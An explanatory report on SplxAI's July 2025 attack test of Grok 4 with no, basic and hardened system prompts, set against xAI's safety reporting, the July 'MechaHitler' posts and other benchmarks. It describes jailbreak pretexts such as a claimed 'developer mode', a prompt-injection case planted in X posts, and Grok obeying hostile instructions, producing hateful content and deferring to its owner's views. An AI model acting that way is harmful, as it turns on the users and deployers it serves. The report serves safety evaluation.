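# SplxAI's July 2025 safety test of Grok 4 and xAI's safety reporting

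## What was Grok 4, and why does its system prompt matter?

Grok 4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer what users type. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and the parent of the social network X, released it on 9 July 2025. Five days later, the security firm SplxAI published a test of how well Grok 4 resisted attacks with and without a system prompt, which is text that a developer, or a company deploying the model, places before the user's messages to govern how the model behaves. Grok 4 resisted almost none of the attacks without a system prompt, and nearly all of them once SplxAI added one.

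xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, which is a developer's public report on a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. (xAI calls its own reports "model cards".) Leading laboratories typically publish one with each new flagship model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted. Outsiders who wanted to know how Grok 4 handled harmful requests had to rely on their own trials and on firms like SplxAI, and the answer depended heavily on which instructions the model had received, if any.

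### Two ways of reaching the model

xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes a model that works through a problem before answering and can use tools, including a web browser, a code interpreter and a search of posts on X. xAI offered Grok 4 to paying subscribers of its apps and to software developers at the same time.

App users paid $30 a month, or $300 for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several lines of reasoning at once. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recorded these prices in *Grok 4* the day after the launch. xAI writes the system prompt for the apps, and users of the web version cannot substitute their own, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published on 20 August.

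Developers reach Grok 4 through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive text back. Customers have far more control when they use the API. In xAI's developer guide, *Chat Completions*, every message has a role. A "system" message sets out how the model should respond, and a "user" message contains the request. Some of the guide's examples include a system message, and others have only a user message. A bank might write several pages of instructions for its chatbot, while a hobbyist using the same model writes none.

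Grok also answers people publicly on X through the @grok account, which has its own instructions. Those instructions became important in July 2025.

### How a model comes to refuse a request

Developers have three main means of making a model decline harmful requests: training, the system prompt and filters.

Training is the earliest safeguard, and its effects stay with the model wherever it runs. A model that has only learned to continue text can write a fraudulent letter as readily as an honest one, so developers train it further on examples of correct refusals. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a coding model from August 2025, describes training data used to teach the model to refuse overtly malicious requests, including some that use common tricks. The data are also used to teach it to put xAI's safety policy above the rest of the system prompt, and the system prompt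 above the user's instructions.

A system prompt takes effect when the model is used, and a developer can change it in minutes. xAI reported in August that putting its refusal policy into Grok 4's system prompt "greatly reduces" how often the model answers harmful queries, because the model reasons explicitly about the policy before it replies. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests before they reach the main model or replies before they reach the user.

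Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on Grok 4 through the API, and someone asks it to write a text message that looks like it came from the bank and persuades people to send their passwords.

An input filter checks the request first. The filters that xAI described in August reject requests involving subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Fraud is not among xAI's examples, so this example assumes the request passes. The model then receives the system prompt and the request together. If the prompt contains a policy like xAI's of declining queries that show clear intent to commit fraud, the model can compare the request with the policy and refuse. Training affects how reliably the model follows the policy and whether it would have refused without one. If the model writes the message anyway, an output filter may catch it, provided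 that the bank or xAI runs one.

Without the system prompt, the model receives only the request, with no policy to consult and no indication that it is working for a bank. The input filter still lets the request through. Unless an output filter blocks the reply, the outcome depends on the model's training. A model with thorough refusal training declines, but one whose developer relied on the system prompt for that policy may well write the message.

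xAI did count on the prompt for part of this work. Its coding model runs with a fixed safety prompt in front of every conversation, and any system prompt from the customer comes after it. xAI gave as one reason that the fixed text "reduces the amount of training required". The company took the same approach in September, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), when it put a fixed safety prompt and input filters on that model's API.

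These documents all date from after SplxAI's test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says the instructions against misuse apparently date from late August 2025. If that is right, Grok 4 received no safety instructions in SplxAI's July test with "no system prompt", but the same test in September would have included xAI's instructions.

### Attacks on a model

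Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. The tests of Grok 4 repeatedly used two kinds of attack.

A jailbreak is a user message written to make a model give help it should refuse. The fraudster in the bank example might claim to be training the bank's staff to spot scams, or tell the chatbot that it has entered a "developer mode" in which its rules no longer apply.

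Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its developer or user. Someone other than the user can supply these instructions. Willison (2025) described a harmless case from February 2025 involving Grok 3, the previous model, which searched posts on X when answering questions. A user named Fabian Stelzer posted a made-up keyword along with instructions in disguised lettering. After that, anyone who entered the keyword into Grok got a haiku praising a product called Glif. The same method could have been used to plant harmful instructions. xAI later acknowledged in its August card that earlier generations of Grok would assist serious crime and were susceptible to "hijacking via injected instructions".

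### What happened to Grok in July 2025

Two episodes that month showed how far instructions steered Grok, one on the eve of Grok 4's release and the other just after it.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed its published instructions for Grok to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July the @grok account, still running an earlier version of the model, began posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users got it to write violent rape narratives. By that afternoon the account had stopped giving text answers in public.

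Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced at length. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. It had run experiments, including ablations (trials that remove one component at a time), to find the lines responsible, and it named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said that in a thread full of hate speech, these lines led Grok to continue in the same vein when it should have refused. The company removed the old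 code and published the new system prompt.

Outsiders could not check this explanation. As Willison pointed out, none of the system prompts xAI had published up to then contained the line about offending people, so they had not shown the instructions the account was actually following.

Grok 4 soon had a different problem. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that on 11 July he asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Another user saw it look up Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, it ran five searches and produced a long comparison with a table. The system prompt that Grok 4 showed him contained no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that the model had information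 about who owned xAI and, when pressed for its own opinion, searched for the owner's.

When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its surname, it replied "Hitler". xAI explained on 15 July that the model had no surname, so it had searched the web for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded in both cases by adding text to the system prompt. One new line told Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

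xAI said that instructions caused the antisemitic posts, but Willison could find no instruction that caused the searches for Musk's views. xAI wrote an instruction to stop those searches.

### Should a prompt be able to do this much?

Some observers thought that xAI's explanation understated the role of its training. Ian Bicking, in a comment that Willison quoted, argued that other models do not turn to racism and Nazism after a small change to a system prompt. Even if the change did trigger the behaviour, he wrote, the fact that it could suggested that xAI took a looser approach to safety than other companies. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was "very confident" that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected that xAI had also been retraining the model.

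Both men wrote before xAI's statement, so they were judging the published line, not the three that xAI later blamed. Neither reported trying the instructions on a rival model. But Musk soon gave their view some support. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quoted a 12 July post in which he said that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political leanings through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model rather than the prompt.

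However, thezvi noted that, by all reports, only the public @grok account had misbehaved, not the Grok that users reached through a private tab. If both used the same underlying model, the difference must have come from the instructions and the surrounding posts. Blaming the prompt is compatible with blaming training, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that training still allows, and good refusal training allows less. So xAI may have identified the trigger correctly and still have had a training problem.

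Running a model without a system prompt is one way to see the effects of its training more directly. SplxAI did this with Grok 4 within a week of its launch.

### SplxAI

SplxAI, also known as SPLX, was founded in 2023 and sells security tools to companies that build products on language models. These include automated red teaming, guardrails for running chatbots, and prompt hardening, according to SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*. Prompt hardening means repeatedly rewriting a system prompt in response to failed tests so that the model resists more attacks. The firm's testing product, Probe, sends prepared attacks to a customer's chatbot. SplxAI's website, *The latest on AI security*, advertised more than 1,000 attack scenarios and listed banks and insurers among Probe's users.

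SplxAI used both products on Grok 4. Its *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) presented the hardening tool as the step that made the model ready for business use, and invited readers to contact the firm's sales team. SplxAI therefore stood to gain if readers concluded that Grok 4 was dangerous without a good system prompt and safe with one. This is a reason to look closely at how the firm reached its result, though it does not make the result wrong.

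SplxAI was independent of Zscaler, a cloud security company, when it tested Grok 4. Zscaler announced on 3 November 2025 that it had acquired SplxAI, as SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025) reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance*.

### Sequence of events, 8 to 17 July 2025

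- 8 July: @grok posts antisemitic messages on X, and its public text replies stop that afternoon.
- 9 July: Musk presents Grok 4 in a late-evening livestream, and xAI opens it to subscribers and API customers.
- 10 July: Willison remarks that Grok 4 has no model card.
- 11 July: Willison reproduces the searches for Musk's views. Late that night xAI apologises for the posts of 8 July.
- 13 July: Riley Goodside posts Grok 4 Heavy's answer about its surname, as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) recorded.
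- 14 July: SplxAI publishes its test.
- 15 July: xAI announces changes to Grok 4's system prompt.
- 17 July: Nolan reports in *Fortune* that xAI has still published no system card, and that the company did not respond when asked whether one existed.

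## What did SplxAI find, and how much do its scores show?

SplxAI built its test around a chatbot for a finance company. Its researchers wrote a system prompt for the chatbot, strengthened it with the firm's own hardening tool, and used Probe to run more than 1,000 attack scenarios. Grok 4 faced attacks under three conditions:

- No system prompt: Grok 4 received user messages only. SplxAI likened this to hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured developer keys.
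- Basic system prompt: a short set of guarding instructions, similar to what an ordinary software company might write.
- Hardened system prompt: the basic prompt after SplxAI's tool had rewritten it in response to failed tests.

SplxAI named GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as Grok 4's competitors, but it compared Grok 4 only with GPT-4o, and only without a system prompt. It gave each model scores out of 100, where higher is better, for security (resisting manipulation and data leaks), safety (avoiding harmful content) and business alignment (keeping to the deploying company's purpose).

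| Model and condition | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic system prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened system prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

SplxAI also reported that Grok 4, with no system prompt, leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attempts. It published a screenshot of Grok 4 giving violent and dangerous instructions in response to a jailbreak that had been online for more than a year. The researchers said this was only their third test run.

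The screenshot is evidence that Grok 4 could fail badly, even if the scores are unreliable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using red teaming as an "existence proof" that a failure can happen and using it to measure how safe one system is relative to another. Such a comparison needs a clear definition of success and a fair way of counting it.

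According to SplxAI's *Model Benchmarks*, the firm's scores give more weight to attacks it considers riskier, so they can differ from plain pass rates. In a made-up example, a model passes 90% of the tests in a low-risk group and 10% in a high-risk group of the same size. Its plain pass rate is 50%, but its score is 30 if the high-risk group counts three times as much. The weighting matters less for scores near 0 or 100. Grok 4 could hardly have scored 0.30 without failing nearly all the tests that carried much weight, or 98.81 without passing nearly all of them.

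### Did Grok 4 need heavy hardening?

Most of the improvement in Grok 4's scores came with the basic prompt, although SplxAI's headline said "We Tested and Fixed Elon's New Model". The security score rose by 93.30 points between the first condition and the last, and the basic prompt accounted for 90.44 of those points (97%). It also accounted for 98.39 of the 99.58 points gained on safety (99%).

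Hardening raised the business alignment score most, by 12.02 points, or about 12% of the total gain. It raised the security score by 2.86 points and the safety score by 1.19.

The case for hardening is stronger when measured by how far each score fell short of 100. Hardening cut the shortfall on security by about a third, from 9.26 points to 6.40, and on business alignment by 87%, from 13.82 points to 1.80. A bank with millions of customer conversations would care about these remaining failures. But a sensible short prompt was already enough to avoid the very low scores that made the headline.

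In CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*, Derek B. Johnson wrote that light prompting had a big effect and that hardening brought only "marginal improvements" in security and safety. The less careful subheadline said that Grok 4 needed "substantial" security prompting. Johnson summed up the lesson for companies as "bring your own security". The story was more prominent because xAI had announced on the same day that federal agencies would be able to buy Grok.

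### How did other models do?

SplxAI soon tested other models under the same three conditions. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025), published three days after the Grok 4 report, covered Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In August, SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and its *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025) covered a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The firm then raised the number of attacks to more than 3,000 for its *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025) and *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025).

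Each cell below gives security, safety and business alignment, in that order.

| Model and report date | No system prompt | Basic system prompt | Hardened system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 14 July | 0.30 / 0.42 / 0.00 | 90.74 / 98.81 / 86.18 | 93.60 / 100.00 / 98.20 |
| Kimi K2, 17 July | 1.55 / 4.47 / 0.00 | 44.56 / 65.08 / 72.52 | 59.52 / 82.70 / 86.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 17 July | 34.63 / 39.72 / 0.00 | 67.98 / 99.20 / 93.81 | 83.69 / 98.77 / 92.97 |
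| GPT-5, 8 August | 2.26 / 13.57 / 1.74 | 43.27 / 57.15 / 43.06 | 55.40 / 51.57 / 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, 8 August | 81.95 / 20.06 / 0.00 | 52.37 / 94.54 / 72.03 | 94.40 / 97.62 / 98.82 |
| GLM-4.5, 11 August | 1.64 / 5.37 / 0.48 | 54.11 / 98.94 / 96.41 | 95.48 / 99.86 / 99.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 25 August | 78.61 / 26.63 / 1.94 | 53.27 / 99.30 / 83.16 | 87.61 / 99.66 / 89.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 22 September | 50.42 / 12.26 / 1.58 | 41.07 / 90.35 / 57.74 | 72.60 / 98.53 / 84.53 |

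Without a system prompt, Grok 4 had the lowest security and safety scores of all the models, but others also scored poorly. Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GPT-5 all scored below 3 on security, and no model reached 40 on safety in this condition. The July report compared Grok 4 only with GPT-4o, so anyone who read only that report might have thought Grok 4's weakness more unusual than it was.

With a basic prompt, Grok 4 had the highest security score in the table, almost 23 points above Claude Sonnet 4 in second place. One possible explanation is that Grok 4 was unusually obedient to whatever instructions it received. It would follow an attacker's instructions if it had no others, but obey a system prompt that forbade the request. SplxAI's lead red-team researcher, Dorian Granoša, similarly wrote that Grok could act responsibly but "just needs strict marching orders". The scores are consistent with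 this explanation but don't prove it, because SplxAI did not test what made the difference.

System prompts do not always help this much. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested attacks on models that use outside tools, covering nine proprietary models, including Grok 4, and four open ones. Adding a safety prompt reduced successful attacks on seven of the proprietary models, but attacks succeeded more often on all four open models. Those four included Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose safety scores rose by at least 60 points with a basic prompt in SplxAI's tests. The two tests used different attacks, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that a prompt that works well against one set of attacks may do little against another.

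### Did every condition face the same attacks?

SplxAI reported scores for GPT-4o without a system prompt in both July and August. The model's security score rose from 33.78 to 81.95 in under four weeks, while its safety score rose only from 18.04 to 20.06. SplxAI did not explain the change. OpenAI may have updated the model, or SplxAI may have changed its attacks, grading or weights. The 48-point rise in security is larger than the 33-point gap between GPT-4o and Grok 4 in July.

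Later in August, SPLX explained why Claude Opus 4.1's security score had fallen from 78.61 with no system prompt to 53.27 with a basic one. It said that some tests, such as those for leaks of confidential instructions and for the promotion of competitors, "can't be tested without a system prompt", so the basic condition included attacks that the no-prompt condition did not. The lower score therefore may not mean that the guarding instructions made the model easier to attack. SPLX gave the same reason in September when DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell. However, it had written on 11 August that it ran the same test on GLM-4.5 under all three conditions.

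It is unclear whether SplxAI ran the leak tests on Grok 4 when there was no system prompt. If it left them out, Grok 4 scored 90.74 with a system prompt on a harder set of attacks than the one on which it scored 0.30 without one, which makes its improvement more impressive. If SplxAI ran the tests anyway and counted them as failures, that would have lowered Grok 4's score for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and might also explain why GPT-4o did so much worse in July. SplxAI's claim that Grok 4 leaked "restricted data" without a system prompt adds to the doubt, because the firm never said what the data were or where the model got them.

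However, the firm's inconsistency is not enough to dismiss Grok 4's result. In the August report, GPT-5 scored 2.26 on security and GPT-4o scored 81.95, so the newer version of the test could still produce very low scores. Claude Sonnet 4 is probably the fairest comparison for Grok 4, since SplxAI published its scores only three days later. Without a prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 34.63 on security and 39.72 on safety, while Grok 4 scored less than 1 on both.

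The business alignment scores without a system prompt mean very little. For GPT-5, SPLX described this category as refusing tasks outside the chatbot's field, avoiding promotion of competitors and preventing leaks. A model with no system prompt has no information about which company it works for, its field or its competitors. All the models scored between 0 and 2 in this condition, including those that did well on security.

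The basic prompt may also have differed between models. SPLX said it based the prompt for GLM-4.5 on instructions that finance software teams commonly use. For GPT-5, it described the basic prompt as "minimal, generic" and elsewhere called it OpenAI's own prompt layer. If the wording did differ, a better prompt could explain part of Grok 4's lead with a basic prompt.

### Practising on the test

SplxAI wrote that its hardening tool "retests until the model resists the original attacks". SplxAI's *Prompt Hardening* describes the version customers use, in which they choose which groups of attacks the tool learns from.

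This is a sensible way to repair a chatbot, but a poor way to measure how well the repair worked. A prompt revised in response to particular attacks will probably do better when tested on them again, even if it is not much better against others. To find out whether Grok 4's hardened prompt worked against attacks in general, SplxAI would have needed to hold some attacks back and use them only at the end, which it did not report doing.

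This objection applies less to the scores with the basic prompt, because SplxAI did not say it wrote that prompt in response to failures. Those scores are better evidence that instructions can protect Grok 4, although they come from one prompt in one industry.

### Who decided whether an attack had worked?

SplxAI's public report did not include the attacks, the grading rules or the number of tests in each category. SplxAI (2025) had launched its model benchmarks in June for its paying Professional and Enterprise customers, and its documentation says that these customers could view the exact prompts and the results for each test.

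The significance of a small score difference depends on the number of tests. If each test counted equally, Grok 4's rise from 98.81 to 100 with the hardened prompt would mean about one extra pass in 100 safety tests, or about six in 500. SplxAI published no margins of error and did not report repeating the test.

SplxAI also did not say how many times it tried each attack. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the number of tries can greatly change the score. Chouldechova and colleagues calculated that an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A tester who tries each attack many times and counts any success as a failure of the model will report a much lower score than one who tries each attack once. The same team also found that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests it examined from a published study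 were harmless, a check that outsiders cannot run on SplxAI's attacks.

The same answers could also make a model look safe or dangerous depending on the grader, which is often another AI model when there are thousands of answers to judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated graders with human judgments of 596 answers. A program trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers but also wrongly flagged some harmless ones. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%.

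Even small changes to a grader's instructions can change a model's score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave a single grading model 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. But clear differences between models remained, as the least safe and safest of the six models in the study kept their ranks under all 12 sets.

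Zhang's results suggest that Grok 4's 98-point rise on safety with a basic prompt is much too large to come from the wording of the grader's instructions. The 18-point safety gap between Grok 4 and GPT-4o is less certain, and the one-to-three-point gains in safety and security from hardening are too small to mean much without more information.

### Could the prompt have made Grok 4 refuse too much?

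SplxAI did not report how often Grok 4 refused legitimate requests, with or without a system prompt. This matters because a chatbot that refused every message would do very well on a test of harmful content but would be useless to a bank's customers.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, examined this problem in 13 models, not including Grok 4. They separated a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general willingness to refuse. They measured the ability with a quantity from signal detection theory:

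d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably.

Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If a system prompt raises refusals of harmful requests to 90% without changing d′, the model's ability to tell the two kinds apart, then refusals of harmless requests rise to about 22%. The model looks far safer in a test that contains only attacks, because such a test doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

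Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly changed models' willingness to refuse. Their effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The evidence is strongest for the ten open models, because the researchers tested each of them on 850 requests but used only about 30 for each of the three leading commercial models. Grok 4 may have been an exception to this pattern, and a finance chatbot ought to refuse many requests that a general assistant would answer. But SplxAI needed to include ordinary questions about accounts and payments to show, as it claimed, that the prompted model was ready for business.

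### Does it matter that SplxAI sells the remedy?

SplxAI stood to gain from an alarming result. It led with the condition in which Grok 4 looked worst, although by its own description that condition was more like a hobbyist's script than a normal company chatbot.

In SplxAI's defence, it also tested other companies' models. It had earlier tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report, and SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* found that model three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI also published results that made its own product look bad, which it could have left out if it wanted only to advertise. GPT-5's safety score fell from 57.15 to 51.57 after hardening, and Claude Sonnet 4's safety and business alignment scores both fell slightly. Kimi K2 improved with hardening, but SplxAI still advised against deploying it.

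SplxAI's written conclusions are less trustworthy than its tables. SplxAI claimed that Claude with no prompt had beaten Kimi K2's hardened safety score, but its table gives Claude 39.72 and Kimi K2 82.70. SPLX said that hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but the table below that claim showed that GPT-5's safety had got worse. The same report recommended real-time monitoring, which SPLX also sold, to catch what hardening missed.

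## Do other outside tests of Grok 4 agree?

Most other outside tests also found Grok 4 weaker than the leading models at refusing harmful requests. However, no other test with published scores gave it an overall result as close to zero as SplxAI's test did when Grok 4 had no system prompt. The strongest evidence comes from two organizations that do not sell chatbot security, Stanford University and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government.

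### Stanford's benchmarks

HELM Safety is a collection of five tests that Stanford researchers run on many companies' models in the same way. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, introduced it because developers mostly reported results on narrow sets of tests that outsiders could not compare. A model scores between 0 and 1 on each test, where higher is safer, and its overall score is the plain average. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, retrieved these scores on 3 November 2025:

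| Test | Grok 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BBQ | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
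| Average | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 short, blunt requests about self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse material. HarmBench has more specific tasks, such as writing an email that persuades a named person to click on a link. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions, and AnthropicRedTeam draws on earlier attempts by people and programs to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

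Grok 4 had the lowest average, and HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between it and GPT-5. On the other four tests, Grok 4 averaged 0.95 and GPT-5 averaged 0.98. Grok 4 usually refused obviously dangerous requests but was much more likely to help with a specific harmful task. A company that tested it with only a few blunt questions could easily have missed this weakness.

The original HarmBench combined its requests with 16 methods of attack. Stanford's version uses direct requests, according to *HarmBench*, Stanford AIMS's entry in a university catalogue of AI tests. Grok 4 therefore scored 0.40 without any attempt to trick it. An attack would probably have lowered its score, since Kaiyom and colleagues found that one automated attack reduced the scores of nine earlier models by about 26% on average.

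In the original version of HELM Safety, two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, graded how harmful each answer was, and the researchers averaged their grades. They chose these two partly because other models sometimes refused to grade harmful text. Because scores are averages of grades, a score of 0.40 does not mean that Grok 4 refused exactly 40% of the requests.

Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* records a test run without a system prompt, which makes it the closest match to SplxAI's first condition. Grok 4 scored 0.92 there, but only 0.42 out of 100 for safety in SplxAI's test without a system prompt. Both results could be correct, because Stanford made plain requests and SplxAI used attacks. Grok 4 had some ability to refuse without a system prompt, but attackers could easily overcome it.

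Some of the refusals may have come from xAI's input filters rather than from Grok 4's training. Stanford released these results on 2 October, after xAI had described input filters for self-harm and child sexual abuse material, both of which SimpleSafetyTests covers.

A second Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, covers risks named in regulations and in companies' own policies. In the scores collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Grok 4 averaged 0.40, the lowest of eight models. DeepSeek R1, in seventh place, averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 averaged 0.93. Grok 4 was therefore weak on direct requests in AIR-Bench as well as in HarmBench.

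Another academic test conflicts with SplxAI's comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-4o. SplxAI had placed GPT-4o more than 30 points ahead of Grok 4 on security, but *aiXamine* (2026) gave Grok 4 a score of 73 for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 51 for GPT-4o and 90 for GPT-5. Grok 4 resisted nearly all the attacks in two of the three groups but scored only 23 against attacks that adapt to the model's answers, on which GPT-4o scored 5. The two teams used different attacks, and xAI's later filters could have helped Grok 4 in the newer test. Even so, SplxAI's ranking of the two models is much less well supported than its finding that Grok 4 could fail badly.

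### What the US government found

GSA planned a test similar to SplxAI's. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in August 2025 that his team wanted to try Grok without a system prompt, then with one, and finally with a "negative" one, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. He said GSA would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then take the results to its safety board.

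On 25 September, GSA announced that federal agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027. The announcement contained no test results. According to an unnamed GSA official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias and tried to reproduce the problems reported that summer. GSA's data office then decided that Grok 4 could operate within the safety team's guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reported that some Democrats in Congress and dozens of advocacy groups still considered Grok unsafe for federal use.

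In February 2026 a less favourable GSA assessment became public. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), a team at the agency had concluded in a report to senior officials that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency evaluates all leading models rigorously, including xAI's, and had "followed established procedures" in this case. He did not dispute the finding in the statement the newspaper printed.

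If "unguarded" meant without a system prompt, which would fit Whitman's plan, the GSA report is the best independent support for SplxAI's main finding. The report would also be consistent with the September clearance, because a model can fail without a system prompt and still meet an agency's guidelines with one. But the quoted conclusion gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether Grok came close to the near-total failure SplxAI found or how far it trailed its rivals.

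Much of the other criticism from inside the government came from people the newspaper did not name. They said that GSA had kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. They also said that Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. Futurism's *Dark Horse*, summarising the same article, added that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. These accounts may well be accurate, but they came without test data.

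Some of them also concern earlier versions of Grok. The National Security Agency reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns particular to Grok, according to the newspaper's sources. xAI released Grok 4 more than seven months later, so the review cannot confirm SplxAI's result. A Pentagon office's decision under President Biden not to use Grok cannot confirm it either.

The Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to allow Grok in classified systems despite the earlier warnings, according to GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary to ask whether his department had put Grok through its usual testing. She also requested a summary of the concerns that GSA and the National Security Agency had raised (Warren, 2026).

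The Energy Department was already trying Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) notes that the department's inventory listed testing before deployment as "in-progress". Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the government's use of Grok.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that the product was accredited for controlled unclassified information. Such accreditation concerns how a system protects information and is little evidence of which requests the model will refuse.

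### Tests from the weeks after the launch

Two other companies with an interest in AI testing published results for Grok 4 in July 2025. The *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) from Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, covered 39 categories with more than 1,600 attempts and reported an average pass rate of 28.2%. Grok 4 passed none of the tests in two prompt injection categories. Its highest pass rate, 64.44%, was on a test of whether repetition could make it leak its training data.

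Promptfoo's low pass rates on prompt injection agree with SplxAI's result. But Promptfoo did not say whether Grok 4 had a system prompt, so it is unclear which of SplxAI's conditions its results should be compared with. The report also gives conflicting pass rates of 50% and 77% for "Security & Access Control" and of 39% and 66% for brand protection. The percentages for individual categories are consistent with about 45 attempts each, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

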